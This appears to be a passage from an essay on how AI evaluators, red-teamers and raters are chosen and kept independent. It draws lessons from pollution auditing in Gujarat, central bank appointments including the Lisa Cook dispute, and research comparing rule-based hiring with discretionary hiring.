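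| Surprise second measurement | A second team repeats some of the tests | Models change, and results are hard to reproduce |
| Bonus for accuracy | Pay that depends on agreement with the second team | No agreed measure exists for the most serious risks |

The biggest difference is that Gujarat had a measurable pollutant. Two teams could sample the same pipe with the same equipment and compare the results with a legal limit. AI evaluators often have neither an agreed measure nor a limit. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators use different scoring methods, often without stating what counts as a pass. Small differences in the set-up, model version or even the timing of a request can change the results substantially. If a second team got a lower risk score, an outsider couldn't easily tell whether the first team had exaggerated, the second had been lenient, or the company had updated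 the model in between.

Some parts of an evaluation can be checked by a second team, much as a pollution reading can. The team could rerun a sample of attacks on a saved copy of the model, confirm that the evaluator performed the tests it described, or compare quoted transcripts with the originals. These checks would catch invented results and careless work. They would be much less useful against an evaluator that ran every test properly and then described an alarming result as "an area for further study". Paying evaluators a bonus for passing the checks could also draw effort away from unusual investigations, which are hard to repeat.

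Random assignment also creates more work in AI than in factory auditing. An auditor can learn to sample a new factory's chimney in a day, but an evaluator may need weeks to understand how a company trains and monitors its models. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for work such as financial auditing, where an auditor must first learn a client's affairs. In AI, keeping an evaluator for two or three years might work better than randomly choosing a new one for every model, as long as the company couldn't end the term early.

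An evaluator can still be biased when the company doesn't choose it. One that depends on a foundation worried about AI catastrophe might gain from an alarming report, and the same formula would apply with the foundation in place of the company. Surprise checks in Gujarat penalised errors in either direction, so an auditor gained nothing by exaggerating pollution. A fair system for AI would also need to penalise both kinds of error.

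In Gujarat the auditors' reports also went to a board that could close a factory. The factories with the most to fear from that board cut their pollution, while slightly dirty factories changed very little. Most AI evaluators report to the company and to the public. More honest reports would tell people more about the risks, but a company that expected no penalty might also change very little.

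## What do central banks show about the power to appoint?

The Gujarat reform took the choice of auditor away from the factories. By contrast, since the 1980s many governments have given up setting interest rates but kept the power to choose who sets them at the central bank, the public institution that controls a country's money and interest rates. Economists have followed the results in dozens of countries, so central banks are a good place to see how much influence a chooser can keep through appointments alone.

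### Why governments bind themselves

Low interest rates encourage people to borrow and firms to hire, but prices usually rise later. A government facing an election may therefore want lower rates than the economy can sustain. Alan Blinder, a former vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, said in an interview that its chairman Arthur Burns largely did what President Nixon wanted before the 1972 election, and that this caused inflation afterwards. Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues (2025) quote the interview in *(In)dependent Central Banks*.

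In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that such a government has a problem even when nobody is fooled. It wants people to expect low inflation, but once they do, it gains by breaking its word, so they don't believe it. Robert Barro and David Gordon built a model of this in 1983. In a common version, the government chooses inflation, π, to make this loss as small as possible:

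$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\lambda\,(y - y^* - k)^2 + \pi^2\right]$$

Here *y* is output, *y\** is the output the economy can sustain, and *k* is how much more than that the government would like. The weight λ measures how much it cares about output compared with inflation. Output depends on surprise:

$$y = y^* + b\,(\pi - \pi^e)$$

where πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they agreed wages and prices, and *b* is the strength of the effect. If inflation is higher than people expected, labour is cheap for a while and firms produce more.

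Let λ be 0.5, *b* be 1 and *k* be 4, with output and inflation in per cent. Suppose the government promises zero inflation and everyone believes it. If it keeps the promise, output stays at *y\** and the loss is 4. If it lets inflation rise to 1.33%, output rises by 1.33% and the loss falls to 2.67, so it breaks the promise. People who foresee this will expect 1.33% inflation, but the government will then prefer 1.78%, and so on.

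The process stops where a further surprise would gain the government nothing. Treating πᵉ as fixed, the government's best choice satisfies

$$\lambda b\,[\,b(\pi - \pi^e) - k\,] + \pi = 0$$

and if people also guess correctly, so that π = πᵉ, this gives

$$\pi = \lambda b k$$

or 2% in the example. Output is then back at *y\** and the loss is 6, which is worse than the 4 the government would have suffered by keeping its promise. Economists call this extra 2% the inflation bias.

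As a remedy, Kenneth Rogoff proposed in 1985 that the government appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does, and then leave that person alone. A central banker with a λ of 0.1 reduces inflation to 0.4% without lowering output. But as the table shows, the remedy depends entirely on who gets the job.

| Appointee's λ | Inflation once people know the appointee | Output | Loss, using the public's λ of 0.5 |
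|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (Rogoff's choice) | 0.4% | *y\** | 4.08 |
| 0.5 (same as the public) | 2% | *y\** | 6 |
| 1 (eager for growth) | 4% | *y\** | 12 |

All three could run the same bank under the same law. The third, with a λ of 1, is also tempting to a government that wants quick results. If people expect inflation of 0.4% because they assume the new governor will behave like the last one, this appointee will choose 2.2%, and output will be 1.8% higher until people adjust their expectations.

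Rogoff's appointee has a drawback too. If a shock such as a jump in oil prices would cut output by 3%, a central banker with the public's λ lets inflation rise by an extra point, and output falls by only 2%. Rogoff's appointee lets inflation rise by about 0.3 points, and output falls by 2.7%. This is why Rogoff didn't recommend someone who cared only about inflation.

### Reading the law and counting governors

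To test these ideas, economists had to measure independence. In 1992 Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti scored the central bank laws of 72 countries from 0 to 1. The score depended on how the governor is appointed and dismissed, how long the governor's term is, who decides policy, what goals the law sets for the bank, and how the law limits lending to the government. The lending limits made up half the score and the rules about the governor only a fifth.

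Governments can ignore laws, so Cukierman and colleagues also counted how often each country changed its central bank governor. A turnover rate of 0.25 means one new governor every four years. A much higher rate suggests that the government repeatedly removes governors it dislikes.

Turnover is a poor measure in other ways. *Does High Inflation Cause Central Bankers to Lose their Job?* (Dreher, de Haan and Sturm, 2007) studied governors in 137 countries from 1970 to 2004 and found that they were more likely to lose their jobs when inflation was high. High turnover may therefore be a result of inflation and not its cause. Low turnover can also mislead, since a government has no reason to replace a governor who does what it wants. *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence* (Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell, 2026) reports a 2014 study's finding that governors who belonged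 to the party in power lasted longer.

In 1993 Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 industrial countries and found lower inflation where central banks were more independent, but no sign of slower growth. Adam Posen objected that countries whose citizens or banks oppose inflation may choose both low inflation and an independent central bank. Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron later found that independence explained little of the variation in inflation once they accounted for other differences between countries, such as openness to trade. EconoFact's *The Erosion of Central Bank Independence* (2025) similarly shows that countries with more effective governments tend to have lower inflation anyway.

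In 2010 Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan pooled the results of many earlier studies and found that the published literature exaggerated the link between central bank independence and lower inflation, but that a genuine link remained after they corrected for this. Ioannidou and colleagues cite several other studies that found the link fragile. The law does seem to restrain politicians to some extent. According to a commentary from Michigan State University, legal protection has helped to reduce inflation and limit the bank's lending to the government even in authoritarian countries.

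But a legal index can't show whom the government chose. Two countries may both guarantee the governor a secure term, while one appoints a career central banker and the other its finance minister.

### Replacing a governor with an ally

Vuletin and Zhu (2011), in *Replacing a “Disobedient” Central Bank Governor with a “Docile” One*, classified turnover by whether a governor left before the end of the term, which suggests that the government wanted to remove a critic, and whether the successor came from the executive branch, which suggests that it wanted an ally. Early exits and replacements by allies raised inflation, but routine changes at the end of a term did not. How often governors change therefore matters less than why they leave and who replaces them.

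*Monetary Policy Shifts and Central Bank Independence* (Qureshi, 2017) used a model of the economy and data from 42 countries, half of them developing, from 1972 to 2006 to estimate how much of the variation in inflation came from governments installing compliant governors. The estimate was about 25% in developing countries and 15% in advanced ones, with no such effect in the United States or Britain. These percentages depend heavily on the model, but the difference between the two groups of countries fits the other evidence.

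### Stronger laws, more political appointments

Ioannidou and colleagues asked whether governments choose more independent people after they pass laws to make the central bank independent. They collected 317 appointments of governors in 57 countries between 1985 and 2020, and gave each appointment up to three points, which they averaged into a score from 0 to 1:

- One point if the governor had no recent job in the executive, no shared ideology with the ruling party and no relatives in it. About 44% of appointees passed.
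- One point if the international press did not describe the appointment as a political move to weaken the bank's independence. About 63% passed.
- One point if academic economists from the country judged the governor politically independent at the time. The researchers wrote to 587 economists and got 262 replies. About 61% of governors passed.

The average score was 0.55, and only about a third of appointees passed every test. Legal independence rose greatly over the period, especially after 1997, but the scores barely moved. Countries with stronger laws did not choose more independent governors, and neither did countries that had tightened the rules on appointing and dismissing them.

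The pattern changed once a central bank gained the power to set policy. Stronger protection for governors then went with *more* political appointments. Ioannidou and colleagues see this as a "seesaw effect", a term from earlier work by Daron Acemoglu and others for what happens when a reform takes away one means of control and politicians who still want the same thing turn to another. A government that can't give a governor orders or dismiss one can only control who is appointed. Outside pressure weakened the effect. Countries trying to join the European Union or borrowing from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) made fewer political appointments under strong laws.

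This is probably the most useful finding for anyone who wants to limit the power to select AI evaluators. A company that had to renew an evaluator's contract, pay a fixed fee and publish every report would have good reason to be much more careful about whom it admitted.

The score has weaknesses. Shared ideology was by far the most common tie, but it isn't the same as obedience. A conservative government may think a conservative economist is the best candidate. The economists also answered in 2020, when they already knew how governors from the 1980s and 1990s had turned out. And ties to one government can mean trouble with the next. Yannis Stournaras went from finance minister to head of Greece's central bank in 2014. Prosecutors later charged his wife, who was acquitted after years in court. Many people saw the case as a way to press him to resign.

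Still, governors who scored one standard deviation higher for independence were 32% less likely to leave early. Inflation under them was about 24% lower, or a little under half a percentage point at the sample's average. The chance of a government debt crisis during their term was about four percentage points lower, compared with an average of 5.5%.

Ioannidou and colleagues warn that political appointments may not have caused the worse results, since governments in trouble may be more likely to send an ally to the central bank. So they also looked at the 11 days around each announcement, before the new governor could have done anything. Returns on government bonds were slightly higher when the new governor was more independent (0.12% for each standard deviation of independence), suggesting that investors, at least, thought the choice of person mattered.

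### What happens after a political appointment

Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell, two of whom work at the IMF, studied 132 changes of central bank governor in 28 economies between 2000 and 2024. They treated a change as routine if it followed clear rules and they found no news reports of friction with the government or favouritism towards the new governor. For the rest, all three read the press coverage and set aside departures caused by personal scandal. They classed 50 of the 132 changes, or 38%, as politically motivated.

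| | Changes of governor | Politically motivated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging economies | 93 | 45 | 48% |
| Advanced economies | 39 | 5 | 13% |

They then compared countries after a political change with countries without one at the time. In the countries with a change, interest rates fell, inflation rose, and economic growth rose in the short run. The model at the start of this section predicts the same sequence when an appointee with a high λ takes over and people haven't yet adjusted.

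For each extra point of inflation they expected, professional forecasters thought an ordinary governor would raise interest rates by 0.73 points, but a political appointee by only about 0.5.

The effects were much larger when the new governor was what Bolhuis and colleagues call unorthodox, meaning willing to experiment with unusual tools or to help finance the government. People's expectations of inflation five years ahead then rose by about a percentage point within two years. When the political appointee was orthodox, these expectations hardly changed. So a government can choose someone for political reasons and still get a governor whom people trust to control inflation.

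That last comparison is less certain than it looks. Bolhuis and colleagues classified each governor using news from the whole term, so a governor who let inflation rise too high could look unorthodox partly for that reason. The researchers also classified only 18 political appointees as unorthodox. Political changes were concentrated in a few emerging economies, and only five happened in advanced economies, so the study is a weak guide to what would happen in the United States.

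Like Ioannidou and colleagues, they found no link between the strength of a country's central bank law and the share of political changes. A study of 118 central banks in the 2010s, cited by the European finance forum SUERF, found that about 10% faced political pressure in an average year, including some with strong legal independence.

### The job before and the job after

Past and future employers may influence a central banker, as well as governments. In a 2013 book on 20 democracies, the political scientist Christopher Adolph argued that central bankers' careers shape their decisions. Those from private banks tended to prefer lower inflation than those from the civil service. They may have absorbed their former colleagues' views or hoped to impress a future employer. Adolph also found that left-wing and right-wing governments chose central bankers with different preferences, and that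 these choices noticeably changed inflation.

A background in finance can also affect how a governor treats banks. *How Do Central Bank Governors Matter?* (Mishra and Reshef, 2019) draws on the CVs of central bank governors around the world from 1970 to 2011. Over an average term of 5.6 years, countries whose governor had worked in finance deregulated the financial sector three times as much as other countries. The governors may not have caused all of the extra deregulation, because governments that want to deregulate may choose governors from finance.

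Rogoff's remedy therefore has a drawback, because the people most likely to have a low λ often come from the industry that the central bank supervises. A long, secure term protects them from the government that appointed them, but much less from the influence of a bank that may hire them afterwards. Banning them from such jobs for some years would address this more directly, but might deter good candidates.

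### The fight over the Federal Reserve

The president nominates the seven governors of the Federal Reserve's Board, and the Senate confirms them. As the Supreme Court described the law in 2026, they serve staggered 14-year terms, and the president can remove them only "for cause". No president had ever fired one.

On 20 August 2025 the head of a federal housing agency published a letter accusing Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whose term runs until 2038, of mortgage fraud. President Trump, who had repeatedly demanded lower interest rates, called on Cook to resign and then tried to fire her. The accusation concerns events before she joined the Board. Cook denies it, and prosecutors have filed no charges. The courts let her stay in office while she fought the dismissal.

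On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the protection for Fed governors is constitutional and that the president must give a governor notice and a hearing before a removal can take effect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that social media posts telling Cook to resign did not meet that requirement, Roll Call reported. The court did not decide whether the accusation, if true, would be sufficient cause.

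On the same day, the court overturned a 91-year-old decision and held that presidents may fire the heads of almost all other independent agencies at will, as Sherman (2026) reported in *Supreme Court says Fed’s Cook can keep her job for now*. The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission, but the reasoning extends to bodies such as the board that hears civil servants' appeals. If Congress created a similar agency to oversee AI, it probably couldn't give the agency's leaders the protection that Cook has.

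The court had suggested in a footnote that Trump could try again to fire Cook if he gave her proper notice and a chance to respond. On 9 October he set up a "committee of inquiry" to recommend whether there was cause to fire her. Cook "shall" attend its hearing, according to a memo reported in PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026). Rugaber (2026) reports in *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up* that her lawyers called the committee "demonstrably biased". One member is Kevin Hassett, who became director of Trump's National Economic Council in 2025. He said the hearing had moved from November to December, according to The Dispute Index's *White House committee on firing Fed Governor Lisa Cook* (2026).

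In early November, both sides asked a judge to pause the lawsuit, Raw Story's *Trump sics ‘committee of inquiry’ on Lisa Cook* (2026) reports. Later that month, Cook refused to appear before the committee, calling the process unfair and its outcome predetermined, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). She was still a governor in early December.

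If the committee finds cause and Trump fires Cook again, the dispute will probably return to the courts. The courts may then have to decide whether Cook lost her job over a personal scandal or over policy, a judgment Bolhuis and colleagues had to make for every early departure in their data. Both could be true, because a government is more likely to look into the mortgage of a governor it wants to replace.

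The administration also put pressure on Jerome Powell, the Fed's chairman. Earlier in 2026 the Justice Department tried to investigate Powell's testimony about the cost of a building renovation. A judge threw out its subpoenas, and the investigation ended, Rugaber reports.

Appointments have caused less legal trouble than removals, because the law plainly allows them. A court can review whether a president had cause to remove someone, but it has no similar test for whether a president chose someone out of loyalty. In September 2025 Stephen Miran joined the Fed's Board while on unpaid leave as chairman of Trump's Council of Economic Advisers, which made Miran an ally from the executive branch by Vuletin and Zhu's definition. At Miran's first meeting, the rest of the committee voted for a smaller interest rate cut than Miran wanted. Kevin Warsh, a former governor and a sharp critic of the Fed,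 had become its chairman by June 2026, according to the Pakistani business magazine Profit (2026).

### Terms, causes and several appointers

The Fed's staggered terms slow the rate at which any one president can appoint a majority of its governors. If all seven governors served their full 14-year terms, one seat would open every two years. A president would then fill two seats in one term and reach a majority of four only towards the end of a second.

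The timing matters because the governors vote. In an economy like the model's, a government might replace a board of seven people, each with a λ of 0.1, one by one with allies whose λ is 1. If the majority decides, the first three allies leave inflation at 0.4%, and the fourth raises it to 4%. Removing one governor early can therefore matter a great deal to a government that is one vote short.

On real boards, though, members persuade one another and the chair usually has extra influence. Presidents seem to recognize the chair's influence, since 92% of their recorded meetings with Fed officials were with the chair, according to research by Thomas Drechsel that Ioannidou and colleagues cite. Many governors also leave long before their 14-year terms end, so presidents usually fill more seats than they would if every governor served a full term.

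Protection from dismissal depends on who decides what counts as a cause. Trump chose the committee that will advise him on Cook's case, and he will make the decision after reading its advice. Cook's main protection is that judges whom the president can't dismiss may review that decision. If a contract let a company remove an evaluator "for cause" and define the cause itself, the evaluator would be only slightly safer than one with no such clause.

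Dividing the power to appoint also helps. The committee that sets US interest rates has 12 votes, five of which belong to the heads of regional Reserve Banks. Each bank's directors choose its head, subject to approval by the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors, so a president can influence these choices only through the governors. In the euro area, each national government chooses its own central bank governor, who sits on a joint council with the others. Ioannidou and colleagues found that a governor's political independence had less effect on inflation in euro countries, which would make sense if one government's ally can't decide much alone.

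People who share the power to appoint can still make the same mistake. Senators from the president's party often confirm whomever the president nominates, and then the president is in effect the only appointer. Sharing the power works best when the people who share it want different things.

### A number to aim at

Statisticians publish an inflation figure every month, and anyone can compare it with the central bank's target, which is often 2%. AI evaluators lack this kind of public check. Ioannidou and colleagues found that where the bank had an explicit inflation target, the governor's political independence made no difference to inflation. The target apparently made it hard for a political appointee to do the government a favour unnoticed.

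AI evaluators have no numerical target comparable to an inflation target for the most serious risks. If the finding about inflation targets carries over, the choice of person should matter more in AI evaluation than in central banking, because evaluators have to rely more on their own judgement.

Central bankers also have a mandate from the legislature and the power to carry it out, which most outside evaluators lack. Even an evaluator who could not be dismissed would therefore have much less effect than a central bank governor with the same protection.

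### The case against independence

Interest rates affect whether people can find work or afford a home, and in a democracy voters can normally remove whoever makes such decisions. An essay published by the Karl Polanyi Society argues that we shouldn't confuse central bank independence with democracy, because it was designed to insulate monetary policy "from democratic structures".

The model partly supports this complaint. When the oil shock hits, Rogoff's appointee accepts a deeper fall in output than the public would have chosen. The people who lose their jobs may reasonably ask who decided that inflation mattered so much. On this view, some of the appointments that Ioannidou and colleagues call political are just a normal result of elections. They acknowledge that their results don't show how independent a central bank should be.

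One answer is to have one body set the goal and another decide how to meet it. In Britain the government sets the inflation target, and the Bank of England sets interest rates to meet it. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor has to explain why in a public letter. Voters can then hold the government responsible for the choice of target and the Bank responsible for meeting it. Ioannidou and colleagues found that Britain's governors were more independent than British law alone would suggest, but did not test whether this division of responsibility was the reason.

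They also recommend regular reports to parliament, decisions by committee and published minutes. They argue that politicians who can see what a central bank is doing may feel less need to control it by choosing a friend to run it.

The same objection applies to AI evaluators. If a few specialists could block a model and nobody could remove them, they would be deciding for millions of people who never chose them. Elected politicians could set the acceptable level of risk and leave the measurement to evaluators, as in Britain, but this would work only once politicians and evaluators agreed on a measure.

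## Do fixed rules choose better people than judgement does?

A government that can no longer give its central bank orders can still appoint an ally to run it. Exams or published criteria would limit that power too, but the limit wouldn't be worth having if they led to worse appointments than an experienced person's judgement would.

### Formulas against experts

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book comparing two ways of predicting what people will do. In the *clinical* method, an expert judges the facts of a case, perhaps after discussing it with colleagues. In the *mechanical* method, a fixed procedure such as an equation turns the facts into a prediction. In nearly all of the about 20 studies Meehl reviewed, the mechanical method did at least as well as the experts.

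In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled many more studies of human health and behaviour. Mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average than clinical ones. They were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and substantially worse in only 6% to 16%. The two methods often did about equally well.

One reason for the difference is that people are inconsistent. Suppose a formula's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with later performance. An expert might weigh the same facts the same way on average, but a little differently each day. If this adds random variation equal to half the variance of the formula's scores, the expert's scores will have a correlation of only 0.41 with later performance, because of inconsistency alone.

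Fixed rules and judgement differ in how they combine information, but people can supply the information for both. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) includes interviewers' ratings among the facts that either method may use. An AI company could have three people grade each applicant's trial work separately, then combine the grades with a fixed formula. The company would still draw on human judgement, but no single person could decide the result.

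Building a good formula, though, requires past cases with known outcomes. A data-work firm has thousands of these for its raters, while an AI company has only a handful for outside evaluators.

### Managers who overrule a test

Hiring differs from most of these predictions because the person choosing may want something other than the best candidate. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that hired for the same kind of low-skilled service job. The firms introduced an online test of technical skills, personality and reasoning, which rated 48% of applicants green, 32% yellow and 20% red. Recruiters saw the colours but could still hire the applicants they preferred.

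The test helped these firms, which had trouble keeping staff. Half of those who left did so within 99 days, often after weeks of paid training. After a site adopted the test, its new workers stayed about 25% longer.

Hoffman and colleagues then looked at what happened when recruiters overruled the test. They counted an exception each time a recruiter hired a yellow applicant ahead of a green one, or a red applicant ahead of a yellow or green one, and divided the total by the largest number possible. For example, if ten greens and ten yellows apply for five jobs and the recruiter hires three greens and two yellows, each of the two yellows was hired ahead of seven rejected greens. That makes 14 exceptions out of a possible 50, or 28%. The average in the study was 22%.

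Exceptions can come from good or bad judgement. One recruiter may overrule the test because an interview showed that a yellow applicant is excellent, and another because the applicant shares their hobbies. A firm can only tell the two apart by looking at the results. If recruiters mostly made exceptions because they knew something useful, those who made more exceptions would hire better workers.

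Recruiters who made more exceptions hired worse people. When a recruiter's exception rate was one standard deviation above average, their hires stayed about 6% less time, even compared with people other recruiters at the same site hired from similar applicants. These recruiters didn't seem to be trading loyalty for productivity either. Hoffman and colleagues had hourly output figures for about a quarter of the workers, and found no sign that exceptions raised output by a sizeable amount.

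The study was not an experiment, and its data include hires but not job offers. If every green applicant turned down an offer and a yellow then took the job, the hire would look like an exception. But the result held when the researchers considered only groups of applicants with enough greens to fill every job. They also looked at greens and yellows whom a recruiter had passed over for a red but hired in a later month. These greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds, and the yellows about 12% longer.

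The job was similar to data entry or marking standardised tests, and people did it alone, so the result probably applies better to raters than to other overseers of AI models. The recruiters also rarely supervised the people they hired, which gave them little chance to learn from their mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues think a manager's judgement may be more useful in complex, skilled work. They cite a study in which reviewers of scientific proposals recognised quality that was not evident from CVs and other measurable facts.

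### Teachers in Mexico and Colombia

A rule can improve hiring even when it is a poor measure of talent. Between 2008 and 2013, Mexico hired some public school teachers through a standardised exam and others through a discretionary process led by the teachers' union. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Estrada, 2015) compared secondary schools in small communities that each received only one kind of new teacher in 2010.

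Results in the two groups of schools had followed similar trends for the previous five years. The schools with exam-hired teachers had started behind the others but caught up after the new teachers arrived. Estrada estimates that going from no exam-hired teachers to only exam-hired teachers raised a school's maths results by 0.52 standard deviations and its Spanish results by 0.31. These very large effects come from a single year of results after the change. The later published version, *Rules versus Discretion in Public Service* (2019), also found that teachers hired at the union's discretion did considerably worse.

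Yet teachers' exam scores did not predict how much their pupils learned. Estrada concludes that the exam helped because the union had been choosing from among the weakest applicants. This fits complaints that people sold teaching posts or passed them on to relatives, since the person willing to pay most for a post is usually the one with the worst prospects elsewhere.

Estrada explains this with a simple model. Suppose the applicants' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 10. Someone who wants quality and can recognise it will choose a 10. Someone who wants quality but can't recognise it will choose a 5 on average, and someone who is selling the job will choose a 0. An employer who knew that the job was for sale would do better to choose an applicant at random, which would give a 5 on average.

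Mexico later made rule-based hiring compulsory. *Rule–based civil service* (2023) found that new teachers' cognitive skills rose as a result, mainly because fewer of them had very weak skills.

A similar reform went much worse in Colombia. In 2005 the government began to hire all new public school teachers through a national exam and raised starting salaries. *The Unintended Consequences of Merit-Based Teacher Selection* (Busso, Montaño and colleagues, 2023) found that the new teachers had scored 17 percentile points higher on their own pre-college tests. But their pupils' scores on the high school exit exam fell by about 8% of a standard deviation, and the share going on to college fell by 3.3 percentage points.

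The exam had pushed out experienced teachers. Within two years, the reform had replaced nearly 50,000 temporary teachers, many of whom had taught for several years. After four years, the share of teachers with less than five years' experience had risen from 10% to 30%.

Earlier studies of the same reform found almost no effect or a small gain. They compared teachers within the same schools, so they could miss the loss of experience across the whole system. Busso and colleagues compared public schools with private ones over two decades, which captures that loss but could also pick up other changes that affected only one type of school.

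Neither exam seems to have been a good guide to teaching ability, so the countries probably differed because of who lost out. In Mexico, the losers were people who may have bought or inherited their posts, while in Colombia they were often experienced teachers. If an AI company required its red-teamers to have a doctorate, the rule might work better than letting a manager hire friends, but it would exclude people without degrees who had spent years learning to break models.

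Busso and colleagues suggest judging teachers by their results after they start work, because it is hard to predict who will teach well. An AI company could do the same with short paid trials.

### Patronage in government

Until 1930, the minister in charge of Britain's Colonial Office had full discretion over appointing colonial governors. In *The Costs of Patronage*, Xu (2018) studied what happened when governors had social ties to the minister, such as shared ancestry or having attended the same elite school.

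According to Microeconomic Insights' *The costs of public sector patronage*, governors with ties to the minister in London got posts with salaries about 10% higher. Governors served for six years and the minister often changed during that time, so Xu could compare the same governor in the same colony with and without a connection. Governors raised 4% less tax revenue a year while they were connected, mainly because they gave the settler elite more exemptions. Both gaps disappeared after 1930, when a reform limited the minister's discretion through an independent board.

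The lower taxes were a sign of bad government in this case, though they aren't always, because the benefits went to a privileged group and the colonies invested less in things like roads. The governors' abilities did not change when the minister did, so revenue fell because of how they behaved in office. Even a minister who chose the most capable of several friends might have had the same problem.

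Close elections offer another way to study patronage, because chance partly decides who wins. In *Patronage and Selection in Public Sector Organizations* (2020), Emanuele Colonnelli, Mounu Prem and Edoardo Teso used them to show that political connections helped people get public jobs in Brazil, and that less competent people were hired as a result. But Voth and Xu (2019), in *Patronage for Productivity*, cite another study of close Brazilian elections, which found that the winning party hired more of its own members, but that they were no less qualified on average than members of the opposing party.

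Studies of the United States also disagree about how much exams improve public services. The Pendleton Act of 1883 introduced them for some federal jobs. In *Strengthening State Capacity* (2024), Abhay Aneja and Guo Xu found that the reform reduced delivery errors and raised productivity in post offices, especially in election years, when many clerks would otherwise have lost their jobs.

In *Civil Service Exams and Organizational Performance* (2024), Diana Moreira and Santiago Pérez studied customs offices after a reform required exams for some jobs. The reform brought in people with better professional backgrounds and reduced turnover, but the offices did not become more cost-effective at collecting revenue. The offices also hired more people for jobs that didn't require the exam.

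### Admirals and their relatives

The best evidence in favour of discretion comes from the British Royal Navy between 1690 and 1849. Voth and Xu followed the careers of 5,848 officers. The most important promotion was to post-captain, the rank that gave an officer command of a larger warship. The Admiralty, which ran the navy, made these promotions at its own discretion, and officers related to its two most senior leaders rose faster. Horatio Nelson, whose uncle chaired the board in charge of most naval spending, became a post-captain at 21.

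The relatives were better commanders. Before their promotion, they had done about as well in battle as other officers who became post-captains. Afterwards, they had about 0.13 more successes a year than the others. A success meant capturing a ship, sinking one or taking part in an action. The average for all these officers was about 0.18 a year.

Relatives also got more commands, but this does not explain the whole difference. When two ships met by chance and fought, relatives were about 23 percentage points more likely to win, and allowing for the number of guns hardly changed the gap. Relatives continued to do better after the admiral who had promoted them left office.

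Voth and Xu think that admirals knew more about their relatives than about other officers. A stranger's captures might be due to luck, but an admiral could tell whether a nephew was skilled. Admirals passed over some relatives, who became post-captains only under a later Admiralty. These officers did worse in command than the relatives whom admirals had promoted early, which would be surprising if admirals had promoted relatives indiscriminately.

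Some admirals did favour their families, and the relatives they promoted did worse. Promotions, especially of relatives, were better in wartime, probably because the Admiralty then had more to lose from a bad captain.

Inherited skill may explain part of the difference. In *Legacy on Deck*, Voth and Xu found that officers' sons captured about a third more enemy ships than other officers, even when their patron had died. The data on family ties are also incomplete, because Voth and Xu could find only 11% of officers in the genealogical records and treated the rest as unrelated to the Admiralty. All the captains they compared were promoted under patronage, so the study can't show whether a strict rule would have chosen better ones.

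The navy's discretion also had limits. To become a lieutenant, an officer needed six years of service and had to pass an exam in front of experienced captains. Beyond the rank of post-captain, promotion went strictly by seniority. The Admiralty therefore used its judgement mainly at one decisive step, choosing among officers who had already shown they could sail and fight a ship.

### When judgement beats a rule

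Discretion is better than a rule when the chooser knows something important that the rule leaves out and has enough to lose from a bad choice. Hoffman and colleagues' model shows how these conditions interact. In it, the value that a manager gets from hiring a candidate is

$$U = (1-k)\,a + k\,b$$

Here *a* is the candidate's value to the firm, which the manager can only estimate, and *b* is anything else the manager likes about the candidate. The weight *k* runs from 0, for a manager who cares only about the firm, to 1, for a manager who doesn't care about it at all.

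Suppose five people apply for a job, and their quality follows a normal distribution. Hiring the top scorer on a test that has a correlation of 0.4 with quality will, on average, yield someone 0.47 standard deviations better than the average applicant. The manager has better information, which has a correlation of 0.7 with quality. The table shows the average quality of the manager's choice for two kinds of personal preference. One is unrelated to quality, such as liking people who enjoy sailing. The other is a preference for lenient overseers, and leniency has a correlation of −0.5 with quality.

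| Weight on the manager's preference (*k*) | Preference unrelated to quality | Preference for leniency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 | 0.18 | −0.42 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.58 |

The first figure in the right-hand column is slightly higher because a manager who cares only about quality can treat leniency as a warning sign.

These numbers are invented, but they show that a well-informed manager with a mild bias can still choose better people than the test. If the preference has nothing to do with quality, the manager does about as well as the test when *k* is 0.5. If the manager prefers leniency, the test does better once *k* passes about 0.4. If that preference is strong enough, the manager chooses worse people than a lottery would, as the union apparently did in Mexico.

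### What an AI company knows and what it gains

An AI company often has the kind of private information the admirals had. It has seen which red-teamers keep looking after the obvious attacks fail, and which evaluators ask for the right records. Much of this never appears in a published report, so a rule based only on public evidence would leave it out.

The company's incentives depend on the overseer's job. Careless raters make its own model worse, so it has good reason to want accurate ones. But the reviewer at a data-work firm who decides which raters to keep may never see the finished model. This reviewer is in a similar position to the recruiters in Hoffman and colleagues' study.

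A company also benefits from a skilled red team if the findings stay private, because it can fix faults before customers or criminals discover them. But a less skilled team becomes more attractive if the company plans to publish the results as evidence that its model is safe.

The conflict is sharpest with outside evaluators, who write partly for readers the company wants to reassure. A lenient evaluator is a risk to the company too, since a serious accident could ruin it. But an accident may happen years later or never, while a harsh report could delay a profitable release next month. The Admiralty learned much sooner whether it had chosen a bad captain, at least in wartime.

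### Which overseers suit a formula?

A formula works best for choosing raters when their tasks have right answers. Many raters do similar tasks, so a firm can check its formula against their later work. The firm could also record every case in which a reviewer overruled the formula, see how those raters did afterwards, and give more freedom to reviewers whose exceptions turned out well. On matters of opinion, a formula can still check whether raters are careful and consistent, but it shouldn't reward them for agreeing with the company.

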